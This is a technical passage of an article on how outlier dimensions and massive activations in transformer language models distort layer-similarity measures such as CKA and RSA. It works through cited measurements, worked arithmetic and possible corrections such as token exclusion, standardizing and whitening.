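A dimension can have a very large variance because of a few rows of the activation matrix, while nearly all its other values are ordinary. Suppose a researcher runs many texts of 128 tokens through a model, and in one dimension the first token of every text has the value 1,000 while the other tokens have values near 0. The column's mean is about 7.8, and its variance is

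$$1000^2 \times \frac{1}{128} \times \frac{127}{128} \approx 7{,}750.$$

If the layer's other 4,095 dimensions have variance 1, this column has a squared-variance share of 99.99%, but it records only whether a token comes first in its text. The CKA between this layer and another then depends almost entirely on whether the other layer also separates first tokens from the rest.

Some searches for outlier dimensions miss a column whose variance comes from a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies an earlier definition by Dettmers and colleagues, which requires, among other conditions, magnitudes above 6 on more than 6% of the tokens. One token in 128 is 0.8%, well below that threshold. In LLaMA2-7B, 10 dimensions met the definition, and in LLaMA2-13B, 25 did, but none of these held the models' massive activations. A layer can therefore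 have persistent outlier dimensions and massive activations in separate columns, and leaving out a few tokens helps only with the massive activations.

### Which tokens carry massive activations

Sun and colleagues call an activation massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the layer's median magnitude. Such values are rare, and in a short input to LLaMA2-7B, at most four of about 40,000 activations at a middle layer qualified. The table gives their measurements for three models.

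| Model | Two largest magnitudes | Median magnitude | Tokens with massive activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 and 1,547 | 0.2 | First token, and the first period or newline |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 and 781 | 0.4 | First token only |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 and 5,296 | 0.3 | First token, delimiters, and words such as "and" and "of" |

Massive activations in LLaMA2-70B exceed 15,000. In each model, they occur in the same few dimensions, such as 1415 and 2533 in LLaMA2-7B, whatever the input.

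These models date from 2023, and Sun and colleagues mostly ran them without a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which many models expect at the start of every text. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of models with and without it. Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B have massive activations only when the BOS token is present. The Gemma 3 models have them either way, but they are much smaller without the BOS token. With it, they exceed 65,504, the largest value the common 16-bit number format can hold. OLMo-2-7B has no massive activations. In Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Falcon-7B, they also occur on ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold", so a rule that excludes only first tokens and punctuation would miss some of them.

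The BOS token can also change which row is extreme. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) reports that Mistral-7B without a BOS token has its massive activations on the first period of the text and not on the first token, though Sun and colleagues had listed the first token as well. Putting the BOS token at the start moved the massive activations from the period to the BOS token. With the BOS token inserted after the period, both tokens had them. In Llama 2 models, massive activations appear at the first position, whichever token is there.

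This could greatly affect comparisons between models. Suppose a researcher compares Mistral-7B with LLaMA2-13B on aligned tokens. Without a BOS token, the extreme rows are first periods in one model and first tokens in the other, so the two outlier columns are almost uncorrelated and CKA should be close to 0. With a BOS token in both, the extreme rows coincide and CKA should be close to 1. Neither score would be good evidence of how the models represent the other tokens.

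### The same hidden state from layer to layer

In most models, massive activations appear abruptly at one early layer. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, located that layer in ten models, including Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini (layer 2), Qwen2.5-7B (layer 4), Qwen2.5-32B (layer 5), and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B (layer 7). There, the feed-forward network (the part that processes each token separately) produces the extreme values, and the normalization step before it affects how large they become. The residual stream then carries them to later layers.

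The reported layer of the jump varies, even between closely related models. Shi and colleagues put it at layer 6 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 7 in the instruction-tuned version, whereas Oh and colleagues put it at layer 2 in Llama-3-8B. Plotting the first token's norm at each layer of the model in question is safer than relying on a published number.

After the jump, the token's hidden state hardly changes. Shi and colleagues studied this most closely in Qwen3-4B, which doesn't add a BOS token. Their inputs came from several kinds of task and ranged from about 10 tokens to more than 1,000. The first token's norm stayed nearly constant through the middle layers, and its direction stayed nearly the same across layers and inputs. The pattern changed in the last two layers, and Shi and colleagues don't explain why. Sun and colleagues had seen a similar plateau in LLaMA2-7B, from layer 2 to layer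 30.

Owen and colleagues found that the largest activations in Gemma-2-2B and some Gemma 3 models keep growing with depth instead of reaching a plateau. This growth should not lower CKA between layers. If a dimension's value for the first token is 1,000 at one layer and 5,000 at another, and its values for all other tokens are near 0 at both, its columns at the two layers are almost perfectly correlated.

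The values also vary little between texts. Over 100 sequences, the largest activation in LLaMA2-13B averaged −1,277.5 with a standard deviation of 14.6. When Sun and colleagues replaced the massive activations in that model with their averages, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on Wikipedia text remained 4.88. Setting the activations to zero instead raised perplexity to 5,729. The model's predictions depend on the large value, but it contains almost no information about the text. A CKA score that depends on this value is therefore comparing a constant present in both layers.

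### How one row can dominate the Gram matrix

The Gram matrix shows the effect of a single extreme token most clearly. In a layer with 768 uncorrelated dimensions of variance 1, a typical token has a squared norm of 768, which is its diagonal entry in the matrix. With 1,000 tokens, the diagonal entries contribute $1{,}000 \times 768^2$, or about 590 million, to the matrix's squared Frobenius norm. Each off-diagonal entry is the inner product of two unrelated tokens, and its square averages 768. The roughly one million off-diagonal entries therefore contribute another 767 million, for a total of about 1.36 billion.

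Now let one token have a norm $r$ times the typical one. Its diagonal entry becomes $768r^2$, and the square of that entry is $768^2 r^4$. This equals the contribution of everything else when

$$r^4 \approx n + \frac{n^2}{d},$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens and $d$ the number of dimensions. For 1,000 tokens and 768 dimensions, $r$ is about 6.9. One token of about seven times the typical norm thus carries half of the Gram matrix's squared norm.

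The threshold rises with the number of tokens, reaching about 14 times the typical norm for 10,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions. It also rises if the ordinary tokens vary mainly in a few directions, because their inner products are then larger. In that case the effective dimension replaces $d$. With 1,000 tokens and an effective dimension of 10, the threshold is about 18 times the typical norm.

Massive activations are large enough to exceed these thresholds. The two largest values in LLaMA2-13B are both on the first token, and they alone give it a norm of about 1,490. If the ordinary values follow a normal distribution with a median magnitude of 0.4, a typical token in this 5,120-dimensional model has a norm near 42, so the first token is about 35 times as long. Heavier tails would lower that ratio somewhat. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the first token would then account for over 99% of the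 Gram matrix's squared norm if the dimensions were uncorrelated with equal variances, and about 94% if the effective dimension were 10.

An extreme token can raise or lower CKA, just as an outlier dimension can. The next table uses the layer with 1,000 tokens and 768 dimensions. The third column compares two layers that share the extreme token but are otherwise unrelated. The last column compares two layers that are identical except that the token is extreme in only one.

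| Norm of the token, relative to a typical one | Share of the squared norm from its diagonal entry | CKA, layers share only this token | CKA, layers differ only in this token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 50% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 98% | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The 0.43 for unrelated layers comes only from having few samples for so many dimensions, a bias that debiased CKA removes.

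Two layers that share an extreme token score near 1. Each Gram matrix has one huge entry and a million much smaller ones, and the huge entry is in the same position in both, so the cosine similarity of the two matrices is close to 1. The token doesn't need to point in the same direction in the two layers, or be extreme in the same dimension, because the Gram matrix contains no directions. Two separately trained models can therefore score near 1 just because both have massive activations on the first token.

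With many texts there are many extreme rows, all nearly alike, and the result is the same. A heatmap of linear CKA between the layers of a single model like Qwen3-4B, computed over all tokens, should show a solid block of scores near 1, starting where the massive activations appear and ending shortly before the last layer. Layers before the block should score near 0 against layers inside it. Whatever the middle layers do to the other tokens would change these scores little. Shi and colleagues did not compute CKA, so this is a prediction from the arithmetic.

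### Moving a single point

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved how far CKA can fall when some of the points move and the others stay where they are. They take a centered activation matrix $X$ and a copy $Y$ in which every point outside a subset $S$ has shifted by a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows, the linear CKA of $X$ and $Y$ approaches

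$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\;\cdot\;\frac{\lVert \bar{x}_S\rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert x\rVert^2}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{D}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the fraction of points in $S$, $\bar{x}_S$ is the mean of those points in $X$, and $D$ is the effective dimension of $X$. The formula does not depend on the direction of the shift. For a large shift, the Gram matrix of $Y$ reflects only which points moved, so the limit measures how well $X$ separates those points from the others.

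If $S$ contains a single point, moving all the others is equivalent, after centering, to moving that point the opposite way. The first factor is then $1/(n-1)$. For a point of typical norm, the second factor is 1, so the limit is $\sqrt{D}/(n-1)$. This is 0.001 with 10,000 points and an effective dimension of 100, and 0.02 in the table's example. In theory, moving one point far enough can bring CKA between otherwise identical representations close to zero.

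Davari and colleagues first tested the formula on artificial data, 20,000 points from two adjacent 1,000-dimensional cubes. They moved one cube away from the other without changing the arrangement of points inside either. CKA between the original and shifted data fell below 0.2 even at fairly short distances. The formula gives a limit of about 0.11.

They then took the last hidden layer's representations of 10,000 training images from a nine-layer CIFAR-10 classifier and moved one of the ten classes in a direction that preserved the classes' linear separability. CKA between the original and modified representations quickly dropped to 0, although one linear classifier could still label both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single image also lowered CKA drastically, but only at much larger distances. Single images rarely lie that far from the rest in ordinary image networks, so the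 whole-class result matters more there, but tokens at such distances are normal in language models with massive activations.

Training can also produce shifted points without anyone placing them by hand. Davari and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier to raise CKA between all its layers while keeping its outputs the same. Accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.5%. In the last hidden layer of the fine-tuned network, some images from one class had moved far from all the other images.

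### Blocks in CKA heatmaps

Image researchers found a similar effect before the work on massive activations. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained residual networks (image classifiers whose layers add to a running sum, as in transformers) of many widths and depths. They plotted linear CKA between all pairs of layers in each network as a heatmap. In wide or deep networks, the heatmap contained a large square where consecutive layers all had scores near 1 with each other. Narrower networks also developed this "block structure" when trained on less data, so the block depends on the size of the network relative to its data.

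Inside the block, the largest principal component explained most of the variance and was nearly the same in every layer. When the researchers removed that component from each layer, the block almost vanished from the heatmap. The other components therefore differed far more between layers than the original scores suggested. But the high scores were only partly misleading, since deleting some layers inside the block reduced accuracy only slightly.

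In a second study, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) asked which images produced the shared component. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Patch Camelyon, a set of tissue scans. For each test image, they measured how far its activations extended along the largest component. Most images had small values, but a small group had values orders of magnitude above the median. These images, which they called dominant datapoints, were the same throughout the block.

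The dominant images had similar backgrounds, which were blue in one 164-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 and white in another that differed only in its random seed. A plain blue image activated the first network even more strongly than the photographs did, while a plain white one had much less effect.

To test whether these images caused the block, Nguyen and colleagues recomputed CKA without the most extreme ones for three training runs of the 164-layer network. Leaving out the top 10% of the images removed the block in all three runs, and in one run leaving out the top 1% was enough. The test set has 10,000 images, so about 100 of them produced the high similarity between a long series of layers in that run. Both studies used an unbiased estimator that ignores the diagonal of the Gram matrix, but the blocks still appeared because the dominant images resemble one another, which makes the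 off-diagonal entries between them large too.

Dominant images raised CKA between layers of the same network, but they lowered it between the blocks of two networks because different images dominated in each. Massive activations should raise CKA between models as well when they sit on the first token in both, because the dominant rows then coincide.

Nguyen and colleagues also prevented the block during training, without reducing accuracy, by penalizing any layer whose largest component held more than 20% of the variance. However, their networks were large relative to their datasets, and they noted that language models, which train on far more data, needed separate study.

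### Excluding tokens, using the last token, and averaging

Boundary tokens can affect measurements of protein language models, which read a protein as a sequence of amino acids. Beshkov and Malthe-Sørenssen (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models*, studied how the representations of 1,377 proteins change from layer to layer in the ESM2 and Ankh models. They treated each protein's representation as a curve through its tokens and computed the effective dimension of the set of curves. An earlier version of the paper included the beginning-of-sequence token for ESM2 and the end-of-sequence token for Ankh. In a correction, they left out both tokens because these have much larger norms than the others and no biological meaning.

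The effective dimension was then higher, but it still grew in the early layers and shrank in the later ones. A separate analysis of which amino acids are each other's nearest neighbors hardly changed. The paper doesn't use CKA, but the correction shows that a few boundary tokens can change the absolute level of a variance-based measurement without changing its trend across layers.

A researcher comparing transformer layers must choose what each row of the activation matrix represents, and this choice determines how much massive activations affect the comparison.

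**Excluding tokens.** Dropping the first token's row solves the problem in LLaMA2-13B, where only that token has massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, the first period or newline also has activations of several hundred, and in Mixtral many delimiters have massive activations too. Dropping rows with very large norms is more reliable. The same rows must be dropped from both layers, because the two Gram matrices must cover the same tokens. It is better to run the model with the BOS token and delete its row from the activation matrix afterwards, because leaving the token out of the input to Mistral-7B moves the massive activations to a period. Leaving it out also makes the Gemma models' predictions worse, so the researcher would be measuring a model in a state it was not trained for.

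Excluding a few tokens does not help when a dimension is large on most tokens. In a mixed case such as dimension 1423 of Qwen3-235B, dropping the first row would remove only part of that dimension's variance.

Using only each text's last token removes massive activations on the first token from the data, but may leave those on punctuation. In Mixtral, if half the texts end with a period that has a massive activation and half end with an ordinary word, the column again takes two very different values, and its variance is even larger than when one token in 128 is extreme. In LLaMA2-7B, a one-sentence prompt that ends with its first period has the same problem, but a two-sentence prompt does not. A researcher can avoid this by ending every text with the same token in the same role. Using only last tokens also leaves far fewer rows, which increases small-sample bias.

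Averaging a text's token vectors divides a massive activation by the length of the text. If all texts have 128 tokens, a first-token value of 1,000 adds about 7.8 to every text's average, and centering removes it. But if half the texts have 100 tokens and half have 200, it adds 10 to some averages and 5 to the others, which gives the dimension a variance of 6.25. Averaging also shrinks the variance of ordinary dimensions. If that variance falls to 0.1 in each of the 767 other dimensions, this dimension's squared-variance share is 84%, and CKA would mostly compare the lengths of the texts. In models with massive activations on delimiters, the amount of punctuation would have a similar effect. Deleting the vectors of tokens with massive activations before averaging avoids both problems, while cutting all texts to the same length avoids only the first.

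## How outlier dimensions enter representational similarity analysis

RSA compares distances between inputs, so the effect of an outlier dimension depends on the distance measure. Euclidean distance depends on a dimension's variance, much as linear CKA does. Cosine and correlation distance also depend on a dimension's mean, which CKA removes by centering the columns.

### Squared Euclidean distance

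The squared Euclidean distance between inputs $i$ and $j$ is a sum with one term per dimension:

$$D_{ij} = \sum_k (x_{ik} - x_{jk})^2$$

RSA then correlates the entries of two such tables, and a correlation depends only on how the entries vary around their average. A dimension therefore counts to the extent that its term differs from pair to pair. If dimension $k$ follows a normal distribution with variance $v_k$, the difference between two random inputs has variance $2v_k$, and the square of that difference has variance $8v_k^2$. For independent dimensions these variances add up, so the share that comes from dimension $k$ is

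$$\frac{8v_k^2}{\sum_j 8v_j^2} = w_k,$$

the squared-variance share again.

In the layer with 767 dimensions of variance 1 and one outlier of variance 100, the average squared distance between two inputs is 1,734, of which the outlier contributes 200. But the outlier's contribution has a standard deviation of 283 across pairs, compared with 78 for the other 767 dimensions combined, so the outlier accounts for 93% of the variance in squared distance.

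When two layers have normally distributed activations, the covariance between the entries of their squared-distance tables is eight times the sum of squared covariances between their dimensions. The Pearson correlation of the tables therefore equals linear CKA with unlimited samples. The three comparisons with outliers of variance 100 have RSA scores of 0.93, 0.30 and 0.07, the same as under CKA. Plain Euclidean distance gives nearly the same scores, because the squared distances vary by only about 17% around their average, and the square root is almost linear over that range.

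Massive activations break the agreement. For a dimension with kurtosis $\kappa$, the squared difference has variance $(2\kappa+2)v^2$, which equals $8v^2$ only when $\kappa$ is 3. A column that is large on the first token of every 128-token text and near 0 elsewhere has a kurtosis of about 126, so its squared difference has 32 times the variance of a normally distributed dimension's with the same $v$. If the first-token value is 36, the column has a variance of 10. Next to 767 normally distributed dimensions with variance 1, it has 11.5% of the weight in linear CKA but accounts for 81% of the variation in squared distances. A few extreme tokens can therefore dominate this form of RSA while having much less effect on CKA.

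### Cosine and correlation distance

Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two activation vectors. It measures this angle from the origin without subtracting the column means, so a coordinate that has the same large value for every input makes all the vectors point in similar directions.

Suppose all 768 dimensions have variance 1, and one has a mean of 28 while the others have a mean of 0. The average cosine between two random inputs is then about 0.51 instead of 0. An input with a slightly higher value in that dimension tilts toward the shared mean direction, which raises its cosine with every other input. Variation in this one dimension accounts for about 28% of the variation in cosine distance, although its weight in linear CKA is only 0.13%.

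Oddly, a much larger mean has less influence on the variation. As the mean $m$ grows, the cosine distance between two inputs approaches

$$\frac{\lVert u - v\rVert^2}{2m^2},$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the two vectors without that coordinate. The constant shrinks all the distances by the same factor, and a correlation ignores such shrinking. With a mean of 1,000, RSA with cosine distance is practically RSA with squared Euclidean distance on the other 767 dimensions. A researcher who picked cosine distance in order to ignore the length of the vectors would then have a score that depends on length after all.

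The table gives the share of the variation across pairs that comes from the outlier dimension when the other 767 dimensions have mean 0 and variance 1.

| Distance | Variance 100, mean 0 | Variance 1, mean 28 | Variance 1, mean 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean | 93% | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| Cosine | 90% | 28% | 0.08% |
| Correlation | 90% | 28% | 0.08% |

Correlation distance is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between two activation vectors. Pearson correlation subtracts each input's mean across its coordinates (a row mean of the activation matrix), whereas CKA subtracts the mean of each column. In the example, an input's row mean is about 0.04, so subtracting it only changes the value 28 to 27.96, and correlation distance gives almost the same results as cosine distance. Subtracting the row mean helps only against a value added equally to every coordinate of an input.

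Centering the columns before computing either distance removes the constant. It does nothing about the dimension with variance 100.

### When RSA equals linear CKA

The agreement between RSA and CKA on normal data is a special case of a more exact relationship between the two methods. In *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, Williams (2024) showed that they largely coincide once RSA includes a centering step. He restated the result in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (2025). He notes that mathematicians working on other problems had already published essentially the same result, for example in 2013.

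The derivation starts by writing squared Euclidean distance in terms of the Gram matrix:

$$D_{ij} = K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}$$

Centering $D$ means subtracting from each entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then adding back the overall mean. This removes $K_{ii}$, which is constant along row $i$, and $K_{jj}$, which is constant down column $j$, leaving $-2$ times the centered Gram matrix. The factor of $-2$ cancels in a cosine similarity, so the cosine similarity of two centered distance tables equals linear CKA for any data and any number of inputs.

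Centering substantially changes the measured similarity for the three texts used earlier to illustrate linear CKA. Their squared distances are 10, 4 and 10 in $X$ and 5, 5 and 2 in $Y$. The raw distance tables have a cosine similarity of 0.83 and a Pearson correlation of −0.5. After row-and-column centering, their cosine similarity is 0.70, the same as CKA.

Pearson correlation subtracts a single average from the whole table, so it doesn't count as centering in this sense. Williams describes cases with three inputs in which CKA is 0 but the raw tables have a cosine similarity of about 1/3, and notes that this is the lowest possible value for three points in a plane. For example, the inputs could lie on a line at 1, −1 and 0 in one representation and at 1, 1 and −2 in the other. The squared distances are then 4, 1 and 1 in the first and 0, 9 and 9 in the second, which gives a raw cosine similarity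 of 1/3 and a Pearson correlation of −1.

Raw cosine similarity works much worse in wide layers, because all distances are positive and most are close to the average. The raw squared distances of two unrelated layers, each with 768 dimensions and one outlier dimension of variance 100, have a cosine similarity of 0.97. Williams leaves open whether RSA should always include centering, but a raw cosine score is nearly uninformative at the widths of modern transformers.

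The link between RSA and CKA changes when RSA uses cosine distance. Twice the cosine distance between two vectors equals the squared Euclidean distance between them after each is scaled to length 1. *Variational representational similarity analysis* gives the same identity for correlations, $D_{ij}^2 = 2 - 2C_{ij}$. Centered RSA with cosine distance is therefore linear CKA on activations whose rows have been scaled to length 1. Because the scaling comes before the centering, a constant coordinate still affects the result, even though centering alone would remove it.

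Nonlinear versions of CKA replace the inner product with another measure of how close two inputs are. Kornblith and colleagues studied one based on the radial basis function kernel, $\exp(-\lVert x - x'\rVert^2/\ell)$, where $\ell$ sets the scale of distance. Williams shows that it corresponds to centered RSA on the transformed distances $2 - 2\exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/\ell)$, which level off at 2. If $\ell$ equals the typical squared distance, an ordinary pair is 1.26 apart, and even the most extreme token is at most 2 from any other. This limits the effect of massive activations, but a dimension with high variance on most tokens still determines which pairs are close.

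Williams's result does not cover the version of RSA that compares tables by Spearman correlation, which he sets aside as hard to analyze. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) uses the equivalence he did establish to apply its CKA results directly to centered RSA.

*Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) used RSA with correlation distance to compare brain activity between people viewing the same scenes, then repeated the analysis with an unbiased form of CKA. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.91 across brain regions. CKA gave higher scores than RSA to a region of the lateral visual cortex and lower scores to early visual areas, which the study attributes to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant components. Brain scans have no massive activations, so we can't assume the two methods would agree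 as closely on transformer layers.

### Rogue dimensions in four early transformers

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how single dimensions affect distances in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, all released in 2018 or 2019. They used versions with 12 layers of 768 dimensions, ran about 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through each model in sequences of 128, and computed the cosine similarity of 500,000 random token pairs at every layer.

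Cosine similarity is a sum over dimensions, so they could split it exactly. Dimension $i$ contributes

$$\frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

to the cosine between $u$ and $v$. Averaging this over all pairs, then dividing by the average cosine, gives the fraction that each dimension supplies. They called the dimensions that dominate "rogue dimensions".

A dimension whose value is nearly constant can supply most of the average cosine similarity without affecting which pairs are more similar. To check for this, they deleted the dimension with the largest contribution, recomputed the cosines and measured the squared correlation ($r^2$) between the old and new values. This is the square of an RSA score between a layer and a copy of itself without that dimension, except that it uses a random sample of pairs.

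| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the top dimension | $r^2$ without the top dimension | $r^2$ without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.370 | 68.6% | 0.213 | 0.214 |
| RoBERTa, layer 11 | 0.696 | 66.6% | 0.591 | 0.319 |
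| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 0.028 | 0.024 |

In XLNet, one dimension contributed 99.0% of the average cosine similarity at layer 10 and 99.6% at layer 11. In the last layer, the top dimension had a mean of 180, while the other dimensions averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. In the older word-vector models Word2Vec and GloVe, no dimension contributed more than about 10%, and $r^2$ stayed at 0.987 or higher after deleting the top dimension.

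The value of 0.046 for layer 11 of BERT corresponds to a correlation of about 0.21. The two versions share 767 of their 768 dimensions, yet an RSA score this low would normally suggest that two layers have little in common.

Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the test with Euclidean distance, deleting the dimension with the highest variance. In the last layer of BERT, $r^2$ was 0.990, compared with 0.213 for cosine similarity. No single dimension dominates the Euclidean distances there, so the top cosine dimension probably has a large mean and a modest variance, like the example with a mean of 28. In layers 7 to 9 of GPT-2, deleting one dimension left $r^2$ at 0.99, but deleting three brought it below 0.04. Three dimensions probably carry nearly the same pattern, so the pattern remains when only one is removed.

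Some of the published numbers look like copying errors. The Euclidean results for RoBERTa and XLNet repeat the cosine results in every row, so they can't support the paper's claim that a single dimension determines XLNet's Euclidean distances. The results for deleting three and five dimensions are also identical in every transformer layer. Neither problem affects the cosine results for deleting one dimension.

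The rogue dimensions mostly separated the first token and the period from other tokens. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the average cosine similarity between two tokens in first position was above 0.99, compared with 0.623 and 0.564 for tokens elsewhere. Researchers later named this pattern massive activations.

These dimensions had much less influence on the models' predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set each dimension of the last four layers to zero in turn and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity barely changed the predictions. In BERT, the gap between their influence on similarity and on predictions was smaller. Macocco and colleagues found that later models also differ, with Pythia-12B needing its outliers for accurate predictions and OPT-13B not needing them.

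### Four corrections tested on human word similarity

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the remaining dimensions held useful information by correlating the models' cosine similarities between words with people's ratings of how similar or related the words are. They used four sets of ratings, with 1,894 words and 4,577 word pairs in all, and averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 sentences. They computed the correlations before and after each of four corrections.

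| Correction | Result | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Standardize every dimension | Most successful overall | Did not help in the early layers of BERT |
| Subtract the mean and remove the top 7 principal components | Generally effective | Last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 |
| Subtract the mean only | Large gains in most models | Last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet |
| Replace each vector's values with their ranks | Better in every layer of every model | Often a smaller gain than the first two |

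Subtracting the mean failed where the rogue dimensions also had very high variance. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, one to three dimensions still controlled the variation in cosine similarity after the subtraction. The effect of removing principal components depended heavily on the number removed. Removing only the first worked better in RoBERTa, but removing components did not significantly improve the results for the last layer of GPT-2, whatever the number.

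Ranking the values within a vector limits how much any one dimension can contribute. If a dimension always has the highest value of 768, it supplies about 0.4% of the rank correlation between a vector and itself, three times as much as an average dimension. (Ranking the entries of a dissimilarity matrix, as the original RSA does, is a different operation and comes after an outlier has already shaped the distances.)

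With the corrections, the late layers matched human word ratings about as well as the middle layers did, or better, because they contained information that the rogue dimensions had obscured in cosine similarity. This changed a common view of late layers. Several studies had found that the last layers of transformers did worse than the middle ones on measures of general language knowledge, and many researchers had concluded that those layers specialized in the training task. One of these studies, by Davis and van Schijndel in 2020, used RSA with Pearson correlation and found humanlike biases about who caused an event in the middle layers of GPT-2 and TransformerXL but not in the last ones.

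That evidence covers only word meaning. Timkey and van Schijndel did not repeat the 2020 RSA study with corrected vectors, so the study's result is open to doubt but not refuted. Some of the earlier evidence also came from performance on language tasks, which a cosine artifact would not explain. Standardizing may improve the match with human ratings and still be unsuitable for comparing layers, which has a different purpose.

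### Measurements on newer models

No one seems to have repeated this per-dimension breakdown on language models released in 2025 or 2026. The closest study is *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026), which measured 19 text embedding models. The largest dimension accounted for 15.0% of the variance in Qwen 2.5-7B and 14.1% in Qwen 2.5-1.5B, but only 0.2% in E5-large and BGE-large.

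A dimension with 15.0% of the variance could dominate CKA or Euclidean RSA or contribute little, depending on how the remaining variance is distributed. If the rest were spread evenly over Qwen 2.5-7B's other 3,583 dimensions, that dimension would have a squared-variance share of 99%. If the rest all lay in a single direction, the share would be 3%.

Random pairs of E5-large vectors have an average cosine of 0.70, higher than the 0.57 of Qwen 2.5-7B, even though no dimension of E5-large has an unusual variance. The vectors must share a common direction. A high average cosine alone therefore does not show that CKA is at risk of distortion, but RSA with cosine distance and RSA on centered data may disagree.

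*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared the token embeddings of six recent language models, which are the vectors a model assigns to tokens before its first layer. It found about 60 times more anisotropy (a tendency of vectors to point in similar directions) in GPT-OSS-120B than in the next model. This measurement doesn't identify individual dimensions, but Qiu and colleagues report persistent outlier dimensions in the layers of GPT-OSS, so it would be a good candidate for repeating the 2021 analysis.

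### Detecting low-variance dimensions with RSA

Researchers also use RSA to test whether a property, such as whether an object is alive, helps organize a representation. They build a table from that property alone and correlate it with the full table. If a few dimensions dominate the full table, this test can miss a property that the representation contains.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, measured how often this happens. In each of 1,000 simulated experiments, they drew 50 objects and 5 dimensions from a set of dimensions that Hebart and colleagues (2020) had derived from human similarity judgments. They computed the inner products between all pairs of objects, added noise, and used RSA to test for each dimension. Each test compared the observed correlation with those from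 1,000 random reorderings of the objects, at a 5% significance level corrected for multiple tests.

Mahner and colleagues found that RSA detected a much smaller share of low-variance dimensions than of high-variance ones. The high-variance dimensions captured broad categories such as food or animals, while the low-variance ones captured finer properties such as being fluffy or orange. The signal-to-noise ratio, which they define as signal variance divided by total variance, was 1.0 in this comparison. That should mean there was no noise, so RSA would have missed dimensions only because higher-variance ones masked them.

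Their own method first splits the similarity table into separate dimensions, then tests each property against the best-matching dimension. Its detection rate stayed high at every level of variance. The comparison favors this method somewhat, because the simulation used the true number of dimensions, which a researcher would normally have to estimate.

An outlier would make the same test less sensitive to the other dimensions in a transformer layer. If dimensions are uncorrelated, the table built from dimension $j$ alone has a correlation of about $\sqrt{w_j}$ with the full table. In a layer of 768 dimensions with equal variance, that correlation is 0.036. If one of the other dimensions has 100 times the variance of the rest, it falls to 0.010. With 50 inputs, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.03, so neither value is reliably detectable. With 1,000 inputs, the standard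 deviation falls to about 0.0014, and both are easy to detect.

Chance correlations shrink in proportion to the number of inputs, so with the outlier present, a researcher needs almost four times as many inputs to detect the same ordinary dimension. Adding inputs does not change that dimension's correlation with the full table, which is still only 0.010, and removing the dimension would barely alter an RSA comparison between two layers.

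## Standardizing, removing or whitening dimensions before the comparison

Linear CKA weights each direction by its squared variance, so a researcher can reduce an outlier dimension's influence by changing the variances before computing the score. Standardizing divides every dimension by its standard deviation, and whitening does the same for every principal component. Simpler options are to delete the largest dimensions or clip extreme values. A researcher can also record the activations after the model's own normalization layer, without changing them further.

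The table shows the results of these treatments for the three pairs of 768-dimensional layers from earlier, in which the outlier dimension has variance 100 and every other dimension has variance 1. The results are for unlimited samples.

| Treatment | Shared outlier, everything else unrelated | Identical, but one dimension enlarged tenfold in one layer | Identical, plus a private outlier in each layer |
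|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Standardize every dimension | 0.001 | 1 | 0.999 |
| Delete the largest dimension of each layer | 0 | 0.999 | 1 |
| Clip centered values at ±3 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Normalize each row, as the model does | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Whiten fully | 0.001 | 1 | 0.999 |
| Whiten with a ridge of 1 | 0.005 | 0.999 | 0.995 |

Without the outliers, the scores would be 0, 1 and 1. Every treatment except the model's own normalization gives scores close to these. These are easy cases, though, because each outlier lies on a single axis and no dimension contains only noise.

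### Standardizing

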